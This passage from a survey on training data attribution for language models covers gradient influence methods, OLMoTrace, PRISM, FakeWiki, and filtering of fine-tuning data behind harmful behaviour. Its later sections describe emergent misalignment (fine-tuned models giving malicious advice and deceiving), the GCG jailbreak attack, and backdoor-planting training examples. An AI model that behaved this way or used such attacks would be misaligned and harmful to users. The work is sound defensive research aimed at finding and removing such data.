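Storing gradients makes sense for a company that expects many queries about the same model. For a few queries, it may be easier to train the model on the output and measure how its loss on the training data changes. For small training steps, this should give similar results to measuring how training on the data changes the loss on the output, because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order.

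*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. The training makes smaller changes to parameters that matter more for the rest of the data. The method then computes every training example's loss under both copies and ranks the examples by the absolute difference between the two losses.

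The method, DABGO, doesn't compute or store gradients for the training examples, but it must evaluate every training example twice for each query. For TrackStar's corpus, that would be 730 million evaluations.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. They took one training step on the examples each method ranked highest and measured the relative change in the output's probability, whether up or down. With ten examples, the change on Wikipedia was 78% for DABGO and 57% for BM25, while TrackStar's 9% was about the same as for random examples. On the books, the change was 355% for DABGO, 216% for Gecko and 103% for BM25.

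TrackStar's poor result conflicts with Chang and colleagues' finding that the examples it retrieves change a model's predictions more than those found by keyword search. Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models than Chang and colleagues did, traced whole generated sentences instead of short answers, and left out the part of the curvature correction that depends on the queries. They also retrained the book model without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on the output most, but they tested only four outputs.

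### The distance to a full pretraining run

Chang and colleagues' store covers the largest training set in these studies, with 160 billion tokens and a model of 8 billion parameters. The largest model with a reusable store is Apertus-70B, but that store covers at most 1.9 billion tokens, because Li and colleagues used 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and cut each one to 512 tokens. Liu and colleagues ran a speed test on a model with 110 billion parameters, using 512 sequences.

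Developers now train large models on trillions of tokens. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a store like TrackStar's would take up about 5,400 terabytes. Heo and colleagues' format might reduce that to less than 400, though nobody has tested it at this scale.

Computing the gradients is a bigger obstacle. At the speed Li and colleagues achieved with Apertus-70B, 10 trillion tokens would take their two processors more than a century. A company with thousands of processors could finish in weeks or months, but it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

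## OLMoTrace and PRISM: tracing by text match and by design

A text search can cover far more training data than gradient methods have so far. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), compares a model's answer with 4.6 trillion tokens, about 29 times as many as TrackStar's store covers, and lists matching documents within seconds. PRISM, from the company Guide Labs, instead changes the model itself so that each prediction is a sum of contributions from learned patterns, and each pattern has a list of similar training texts.

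### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens

*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) announced OLMoTrace in April 2025 as a feature of Ai2's chat website. It works with Ai2's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents, including the fine-tuning data.

Scanning all of this text for every answer would take far too long. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, keeps the half that would contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions this way takes about 40 steps.

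For each word of the answer, the tool finds the longest match starting there with one lookup instead of trying every length. It searches the sorted list for all the text from that word to the end of the answer. The full text is rarely in the list, but the entry with the longest matching beginning is always right next to where that text would be.

Suppose a model writes "The tower was built for the 1962 fair". Its training data consists of document A, "The tower was built of steel", and document B, "This hall was built for the 1962 fair".

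| Starting word | Longest match | Document | Part of a longer match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | The tower was built | A | No |
| tower | tower was built | A | Yes |
| was | was built for the 1962 fair | B | No |
| built | built for the 1962 fair | B | Yes |

The tool discards matches that lie inside longer ones, so the first and third remain. It then keeps the least probable matches, up to 5% of the answer's token count, rounded up. It estimates a match's probability by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, which favours long matches with rare words. If each word here is one token, only "was built for the 1962 fair" remains. The user would see document B, which is about a different building. Every word of the answer occurs in a matching passage, yet neither document states that the tower was built for the fair.

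For each remaining match, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It ranks them by BM25 keyword search, using the prompt and the answer as the query. In a test on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document shown averaged 1.82, and the first five averaged 1.50. About 37% of the first documents scored below 2, meaning they were off topic, too broad or not informative enough. A human expert rated an earlier version slightly higher than GPT-4o did, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73. The ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic, not whether it supports the answer.

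Ai2 continued to use OLMoTrace, which it now spells OlmoTrace, with its next generation of models. In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data". The programmer Simon Willison quotes the announcement's description of OlmoTrace as part of the release.

### What a match shows

A match proves that the words were in the training data. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in several documents. A user can open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence or citations for it. The model might have learned the fact from differently worded texts and written the same sentence without any of these documents.

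Matches can also fall mostly in parts of an answer that matter little. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Some of this difference is expected because a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it. Still, the matches do little to explain why the model decided as it did.

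The method misses paraphrases because changing one word breaks a match in two. In code, a model can copy a program's structure and rename only the variables. If a renamed variable appears every eight tokens, no match with the original can be longer than seven. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, therefore combine two looser searches. A neural network first finds the 100 programs most similar to a fragment, and a plagiarism detector called Winnowing then compares short strings of characters, many of which renaming leaves unchanged.

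Gurioli and colleagues tested this on 100,000 programs, replacing some of the frequent words in each fragment with random strings. Their method ranked the true source about as well as Winnowing alone for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. Because the fragments came from real programs rather than model output, the test measures how well the method handles renaming, but not how often models copy code with renamed words.

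Text matching cannot find borrowing that doesn't repeat the source's wording. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) notes that it may work for some facts but not for the style of creative writing. It is also poorly suited to tracing abilities. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who used influence functions to investigate where a model's social reasoning came from, although OLMoTrace was available for the same family of models.

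### Prototypes in the last layer

PRISM leaves most of a transformer unchanged and adds a set of vectors, called prototypes, just before the output. The largest version has 16,384 prototypes. The model learns them during training along with its other parameters, and each ends up near the activations of a cluster of similar training tokens.

An ordinary transformer multiplies the last layer's activation z by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. PRISM compares z with each prototype by cosine similarity, sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the highest ones, 32 in the largest version. It then splits z into a weighted sum of these prototypes and a remainder r:

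z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Each pᵢ is a prototype and aᵢ is its similarity to z. Multiplying by W gives the token scores:

Wz = a₁Wp₁ + a₂Wp₂ + … + Wr

Each prototype's contribution to each token's score is therefore exact. Suppose "help" gets 2.0 from one prototype, 0.6 from another and 0.3 from the remainder, for a total of 2.9. Switching off the first prototype while keeping everything else fixed lowers the score to exactly 0.9.

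*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about how something broken can be fixed with "a little". One prototype, which represents common phrases, favours "bit". Another favours "help", "work" and "fix", and a third favours "love", "care" and "effort". For each prototype, PRISM can show training passages with similar activations.

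Two extra terms in the training loss keep the prototypes close to real data. One pulls each prototype towards its nearest token activation, and the other pulls each activation towards its nearest prototype. On the children's stories, these terms raised the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest activation from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. A third term makes the remainder small but not negligible. Dropping the remainder raised the loss by 0.64, compared with 8.08 for dropping the prototypes.

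In the version of *PRISM* that Ley and Adebayo (2025) announced, tracing takes a single forward pass, which shows which prototypes are active. The software then looks up each active prototype's stored list of training passages. The lookup usually gives equal credit to every passage on a prototype's list, so it identifies groups of similar texts without ranking the texts within a group.

For a finer ranking, Ley and colleagues calculate influence functions for the prototypes alone and store a short record for each training token. On a model with 124 million parameters, this method was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, but only about twice as fast without the stored records. Its rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, but the comparison used only five query texts, and EK-FAC's estimates are uncertain.

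### The cost in accuracy

Guide Labs trained PRISM models with about 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Ley and Adebayo reported that the models stayed within 5% of ordinary models on prediction loss and standard benchmarks. A small percentage rise in loss can mean a larger rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. At 774 million parameters, PRISM's loss was 4.6% higher than the ordinary model's, and its perplexity was 14% higher.

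The table gives results from Ley and colleagues' later paper for models trained on 10 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC are collections of web text. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Size and training data | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
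| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The largest model did well on FineWeb-Edu, where Ley and colleagues used more prototypes and let fewer be active at once. On Nemotron-CC, its loss was slightly more than 5% above the ordinary model's, and it needed over 40 billion tokens to reach the perplexity the ordinary model reached after 10 billion. PRISM trained at 97% of the ordinary model's speed, so the extra computation per token is small, but a developer might have to train for much longer to get the same quality.

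### Whether a prototype is a cause

A prototype does have a causal effect on the output, because changing its contribution changes the token scores. To reduce sexual content, Ley and colleagues found 86 prototypes associated with it and suppressed them during generation. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while the rating for text quality barely changed.

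Training passages appear on a prototype's list because their activations resemble the prototype, but nobody has shown that removing them from the training data would change the answer. Retraining without them would also change the earlier layers, which decide which prototypes become active. Ley and colleagues acknowledge this and call for retraining studies. Their suppression experiment can't replace such a study because it subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which pushes the model away from sexual content instead of just removing what it learned from certain texts.

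Many prototypes also make poor explanations. By Ley and Adebayo's count, more than half represent word forms and grammar. A list of passages in which a similar ending follows a similar word may be accurate, but it would do little to help someone find where a false claim came from.

Guide Labs' later *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Instead of prototypes, the model uses about 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs defined in advance and about 100,000 that it learned. To trace a passage, it shows how the passage's concepts are distributed across sources such as Wikipedia and ArXiv. Guide Labs describes this as identifying the training data that "drove the output", but the distribution only shows where the concepts occur. A concept could be common in Wikipedia even if the model learned it mainly from other sources.

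### Invented articles with known sources

PRISM's lists and OLMoTrace's matches are hard to check on real data, because nobody knows which documents taught a model a given fact. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki, a benchmark in which the source is known. It has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. The Microsoft researchers further trained nine existing models on these articles and on rewritten versions, then asked five short questions about each article.

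The benchmark is designed to make shared words a poor guide to the source. Some rewritten versions of an article paraphrase it or place the necessary facts in a new context, and these count as correct sources. "Anti-documents" keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed for the answers. For example, if a question asks when an invented composer founded a school, the anti-document might describe the composer and the school without the date. A search for similar text would still rank it highly.

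The questions also come in four disguised forms. One replaces words according to a key, one adds a role-play, one surrounds the question with irrelevant text and one asks it indirectly. The measure is Recall@10, the share of answers for which at least one correct source is among the first ten documents.

Li and colleagues' best method, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that compares an answer with a document. It can use the language model's activations for both, as well as ordinary text features. They trained it on answers to questions about 80% of the articles, with anti-documents among the wrong choices, and tested it on the rest. They also tested SteerFuse, which needs no such training and combines a text search with a similarity score based on activations.

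| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

In the summary on Microsoft's website, Li and colleagues give 35.0% for the best of seven text searches. The full paper compares eleven, which raises the figure to 37.3%. ScoringModel's average is 52.2% in both. The comparison favors text search in one respect because it uses the best of the eleven searches for each model and form of question, and an investigator could not know beforehand which search that would be.

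It is less favorable in another respect, because the eleven methods do not include BM25, which reliably found the sources of invented facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. MinHash was the only one based on word overlap, and it estimates how much of two whole texts is the same. On the two largest models, it found a correct source at most 0.1% of the time, but a short answer overlaps very little with a whole article even if every word comes from it. FakeWiki therefore doesn't establish how OLMoTrace would perform, though short answers would give OLMoTrace few long passages to match.

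ScoringModel also needs training examples with known sources, which a developer wouldn't have for ordinary web text. Even with these examples, it found none of the correct sources for 82% of the indirect questions. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank does not definitively establish causation.

### Answers that came from the prompt

In FakeWiki, the model has to recall facts from its training data. But in everyday use, people often paste a text into the prompt and ask about it. A tool that searches only the training data can then credit the wrong source.

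If a user pastes in a news article and asks for its main point, the model may answer by copying a sentence from it. If the same article is in the training data, OLMoTrace will match the sentence and may rank the training copy first, even though the model may not have relied on that copy, since the sentence was already in the prompt. Using the prompt to rank documents makes the training copy more likely to come first, because it shares so many words with the pasted text.

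PRISM has a similar weakness. It compares its prototypes with the last activation, which already combines what the model learned in training with what attention has brought in from the prompt. A name copied from the prompt would still activate some prototypes, and the training passages listed for them may never mention the person.

A simple check is to remove the pasted text and run the model again. If the answer disappears, it depended on that text. If the answer stays the same, the model could have produced it from training alone, but it may still have copied it from the prompt the first time.

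Methods that score parts of the prompt do not yet resolve the confusion either. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller built a test from 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity in *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*. Each question comes with some passages the model had seen in fine-tuning and some it had not. Attribution scores separated the two kinds little better than chance, and fine-tuning on a passage changed how the methods ranked the parts of the prompt. Trinh and colleagues describe the project as work in progress.

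## Concept Influence and SafeTulu: finding the training data behind harmful behaviour

A harmful behaviour is harder to trace to training data than a fact, because no single answer represents it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give malicious advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad medical advice and other narrow datasets. A developer whose model behaves this way wants to know which training examples to remove.

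An influence function ranks training data by its effect on a specific output, so the ranking can depend on incidental details of that output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The most influential training texts for this answer were about topics such as legal terms and tax relief. The Concept Influence method instead measures the effect of training data on a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". Its top texts for the same answer were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

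### From an influence function to a probe

Kowal and colleagues show that simplifying Concept Influence step by step turns it into a linear probe, the kind of classifier that companies use to screen prompts. Let a(x) be the activation at one layer for a test prompt x, and let v be the direction for the trait. The activation of the trait is the dot product v·a(x). Putting this in place of the output in the influence function gives

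influence of z on the trait = −∇(v·a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is a training example and H is the Hessian. (The paper omits the minus sign, but with it a positive score means that training on z strengthens the trait.) This step discards the exact wording of the output, so the result depends on how well v represents the trait.

The next step replaces H with the identity matrix. This discards the curvature correction, which TracIn also leaves out. By the chain rule, the score becomes

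−v · M g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activation, and M is a square matrix that depends on both prompts. M describes how a small training step on z changes the activation for x. In a single linear layer, M is the identity matrix times the dot product of the two inputs, so training on one input doesn't affect another that shares no features with it.

Replacing M with the identity as well leaves −v·g, which no longer includes the test prompt. The score therefore assumes that whatever the model learns from a training prompt carries over equally to every other prompt. Researchers studying emergent misalignment want to find out whether this is true.

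The vector −g is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between two activations, one for the training response y and one for the response y′ that the model would give by itself:

projection difference = v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

where p is the training prompt. This substitution is a plausible approximation and does not follow from the algebra. Chen and colleagues had already used the same formula in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions linked to character traits.

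Projection difference requires the model to generate its own response to every training prompt. The simplest score, v·a(p, y), leaves out that response and applies a linear probe to the training example, so it doesn't compare the example with what the model already does. Suppose one training response scores 5 for "evil" and the model's own response scores 4.8, while a second training response scores 3 and the model's own scores −1. The probe ranks the first example higher, but training on it would change the model little. Projection difference gives 0.2 and 4, so it ranks the second higher.

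The probes in Gemini and Claude compute the same kind of dot product for prompts in deployment. Each step of the derivation adds an assumption that may be false, so it does not show that every probe score measures influence. But it does suggest that a probe should work as an attribution method when the training data resemble the situations in which the harmful behaviour appears.

### Filtering data and retraining

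Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmful and the rest benign. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the mixtures, ranked the examples with each method, and retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked examples. A language model then rated the models' answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

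Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. For evil on Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, training on the whole mixture gave an evil score of about 1, and training on the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times as high.

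The simpler scores did well on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful training examples resemble evil answers. On the mathematics data, the probe sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples, perhaps because incorrect mathematics does not resemble an evil answer. For sycophancy on Qwen, projection difference worked best on the opinions and medical data. Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting the projection of its own answers helped.

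Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the probe, 142 with projection difference, 1,170 with Concept Influence and 1,161 with influence functions. The last two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. The probe and projection difference also need only the original model, so a developer can use them to check a dataset before training on it.

On OASST1, a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers, the probe gave the best results overall. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the probe ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Both evil scores are very low out of 100, so the problem is much milder here than with the artificial datasets.

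All of these tests start with a trait that someone has already named. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) instead starts with an observed change. It compares a model's responses to the same prompt before and after preference training, which teaches the model to favour one of two responses. The difference between the average activations for the new and old responses gives the direction to trace. Computing both averages with the original model worked better than using the trained model for the new response.

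### Differences among harmful examples

If half of a dataset is harmful, a method can succeed by telling the two halves apart. A harder test is to find the most damaging examples in a dataset that is entirely harmful. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 5,900 examples of bad career advice in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Two of these researchers had also worked on Concept Influence, so the studies are not fully independent.

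They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on the data, sampled its answers to 44 unrelated questions and had another model rate the answers. To get a target for EK-FAC, they weighted the gradient of each answer by how much more or less misaligned it was than other answers to the same question. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English, then largely cancel out.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers after retraining without 20% of the data. Each figure is an approximate average over 12 training runs. The baseline is WildGuard's rating of how harmful each example is.

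| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential by EK-FAC | 40% |
| Least influential by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful by WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful by WildGuard | 47% |

When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But EK-FAC's ranking was at least as useful for changing the model's behaviour, so it measured something that WildGuard's harmfulness scores did not. Cosine similarity between gradients did nearly as well as EK-FAC and takes far less computation.

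These results are more encouraging than those of Luo and colleagues, who deleted only 2.5% of their data, perhaps too little for the effects to stand out from the noise. But removing the worst fifth of the examples still left a model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it, so filtering is unlikely to fix a model if most of its fine-tuning data is harmful.

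The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models and found that scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but not as much as that other model's own scores did.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when none of the data looks harmful. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers. Fine-tuning on these raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. *Follow the Gradient* applies the idea to Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples.

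The method, SimpleLoRIF, uses LoRIF's compressed gradients but drops the curvature correction and computes gradients only for the last four blocks of layers. With a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, it processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 processors.

The researchers first tested whether gradients could link insecure code to the unrelated harmful answers it causes. In models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, they compared the gradients of harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs. On Mistral Small 24B, the insecure programs' gradients were more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUROC of 0.865. On Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the AUROC was only 0.604. The same test on the models before fine-tuning gave 0.431 and 0.552, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so these gradients would not have been useful for predicting the harmful behaviour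 before fine-tuning.

The signal also did not transfer reliably between models. When the fine-tuned Qwen computed the gradients for Mistral's harmful answers, the AUROC fell to 0.247, meaning secure programs usually scored higher than insecure ones.

For Tulu 3, the target was a set of 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The researchers removed the 20% of training examples whose gradients were most similar to the target's and called the remaining data SafeTulu. They fine-tuned four models on it and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs. It also gives results for three other ways of choosing the 20% to remove: at random, with the earlier gradient method from Luxi He and colleagues, and with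 a language model that rated how unsafe each example looked.

| Model | All data | Random | Judge | Earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen, or 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu also gave the lowest attack success rates under ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several turns, though the reductions were only 3 to 7 points.

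The language-model judge was a weaker baseline than it seems. It rated examples from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed 15.4% to 15.6% of the examples in most of the mathematics and code subsets. Such uniform rates suggest that nearly all of these examples had the same score, so the ones removed were chosen at random. If so, the judge rated only about 5% of Tulu 3 as unsafe. When the researchers removed 5% of the data for Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate was 36.3% with the judge and 35.0% with gradients, a difference well within the margin of error.

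The gradient method's advantage over the judge appeared when more data was removed. Its lowest success rate was 30.3%, with 20% of the data removed, while the judge's lowest was 35.0%, with 10% removed. With 40% removed, the gradient method's rate rose to 39.0%, slightly worse than with no filtering, so a developer would have to test several amounts.

Filtering had little effect on capabilities. Qwen's score on competition mathematics problems rose from 26.3% to 32.7%, but removing random examples instead raised it to 31.2%, so most of the gain probably did not depend on using gradients to choose the examples. Olmo's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 14.4% to 13.6%. The models' refusal rates on harmless requests stayed within four percentage points of the original, so they did not become safer by refusing everything.

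The removed examples may offer clues about what weakens safety. In one mathematics subset, they were 1.7 times as likely as the kept examples to contain a Python error message. In another subset, requests for a simple Python function were overrepresented among the removed examples. The researchers suggest that direct answers might reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they did not test this by retraining a model with only these kinds of example removed.

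### Long answers and the choice of target

SafeTulu uses known unsafe responses as its target instead of the model's own harmful answers. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that the choice of target matters because the gradient for an answer is the sum of the gradients of all its tokens, and a long harmful answer consists mostly of ordinary words. When they tested single tokens as targets, "and", "the" and "on" were almost useless for finding unsafe training data, while words such as "poison" and "weapon" worked much better.

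Their method, DABUF, therefore begins by searching for a few clearly unsafe training examples. Llama Guard screens the dataset, and people check the candidates (fewer than 200 in each experiment). DABUF then ranks all the training data by gradient similarity to the confirmed examples.

Pan and colleagues hid 97 unsafe conversations from ToxicChat among about 41,600 harmless ones, and added 127 examples in which an assistant responded safely to an unsafe prompt. The AUPRC was 0.047 with the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's own answers as the target and 0.520 with the confirmed examples as the target, compared with 0.445 for WildGuard and 0.307 for GradSafe. On a similar test with XSTest, WildGuard outperformed DABUF, 0.859 to 0.741.

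Removing the 100 examples that DABUF ranked highest and retraining gave the safest models on both datasets, but the test sets were tiny. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded on 26 of 30 ToxicChat prompts after filtering with DABUF and on 27 after filtering with WildGuard. On XSTest, they succeeded on one of 20 prompts with DABUF and three with WildGuard.

DABUF may be more useful for harms that moderation classifiers do not cover. Pan and colleagues changed the stated occupation to "nurse" in 150 biographies of female physicians and mixed these with 10,000 normal biographies. Because the answers are only a word or two long, they could use the model's biased answers directly as the target. DABUF's AUPRC was 0.474 on Llama-3-8B and 0.530 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.089 for a general text-similarity measure. Removing the 100 highest-ranked examples reduced the gap between men and women in how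 often the model recognised a physician from 16 to 14 percentage points on Llama and from 8 to 2 on Gemma.

RepT (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*) handles long answers by using only the point where the answer begins. It represents each example by two vectors from one layer. One is the activation of the last prompt token, which summarises the request. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first response token, the same kind of gradient as g in the derivation of Concept Influence. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the harmful answer.

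Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones. RepT's AUPRC was at least 0.997 on all three models they tested, while the next-best method, LESS, reached between 0.59 and 0.73. LESS adjusts parameter gradients for the optimiser, compresses them and compares them by cosine similarity. RepT also found almost all the examples that planted a backdoor, while no other method scored above 0.12 on that task.

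Once RepT has found a training example, it can score the example's individual tokens. Li and colleagues trained a model on false statements that gave the chemical symbol for silver as Na, which is the symbol for sodium. When the model repeated the error, RepT's scores highlighted "Na" in the responsible training texts. This could help someone correct a text instead of deleting it.

### Refusals that resemble harmful examples

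The clean data in RepT's harmful-content test were ordinary instructions, so a method could find the harmful examples by recognising harmful requests alone. Real fine-tuning data also contain harmful requests followed by refusals, which teach a model to be safe. A filter that removes these refusals along with the harmful answers may do more harm than good.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested many methods with and without such refusals. For each of three sources of unsafe data, they hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. A second version added 66 to 121 harmful requests with safe responses. The table gives the average AUPRC, where guessing would give less than 0.01. The attribution methods used Llama 3.1 8B, except EK-FAC, which ran on Llama 3.2 1B because it needed too much memory for the larger model.

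| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradients, cosine similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Adding about a hundred refusals barely affected the classifiers but greatly reduced the accuracy of every attribution method. RepSim went from nearly perfect to well below WildGuard. RepSim compares the last activation of each example, which evidently reflects the subject of a conversation more than whether the assistant complied. GradSafe scored 0.546 both with and without the refusals, and its scores on each data source were also identical to three decimals. GradSafe is designed to look only at the prompt, and the added prompts are harmful, so the unchanged score is surprising and may be an error.

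These results cast doubt on RepT's near-perfect scores, because half of its description of an example closely resembles RepSim's. The other half might help, since a refusal usually begins with a different word than a harmful answer does, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

SafeTulu has the same weakness. Its filter removed 39% and 41% of two subsets that Tulu 3 includes for safety training, about twice the overall rate, and the removed examples included plain refusals of illegal requests. The models still became safer on balance, but a filter that kept the refusals might work better.

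Jiao and colleagues also confirmed that a model's own harmful answers make a poor target. On one small model, using these answers as the target instead of known unsafe examples reduced the AUPRC of LESS from 1.000 to 0.002 on data from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests.

Filters that were better at finding unsafe data did not always produce safer models. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 top-ranked examples and retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the version of the data without refusals. On ToxicChat prompts, the share of fully harmful answers fell from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS and to 27.3% with WildGuard, even though WildGuard was better at identifying unsafe examples on average. This agrees with what Paulo and colleagues found for bad advice. It is unclear whether LESS would keep this advantage if the data included refusals.

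### Choosing useful data and tracing altered facts

DATE-LM also tests whether attribution can select good training data. In one task, each method selected 100,000 of a million passages for further pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model. At the later of two stages, the average score on seven benchmarks was 49.8% with random passages, 50.3% with gradient similarity and 50.6% with a simple classifier of educational value. Compared with random selection, gradient similarity took about eleven times as much computation and the classifier took 7% more.

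The results were similar for fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.2% on a general knowledge test after training on random examples and 62.4% after training on examples chosen by a variant of RepSim. Examples chosen by gradient similarity and LESS gave 58.4% and 60.0%, so neither method improved on random selection.

Gradient methods traced facts better than keyword search once Jiao and colleagues made shared words less helpful. In an older benchmark, the supporting texts closely resemble the questions. There, with Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 keyword search found 87% of the right texts and the best gradient method found 26%. For the new test, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in half of the relevant training examples, for instance changing "Italy" to "Canada", and traced the false answers that the model learned as a result. BM25 found 31% of the altered examples, while RepSim and gradient similarity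 each found 63%.

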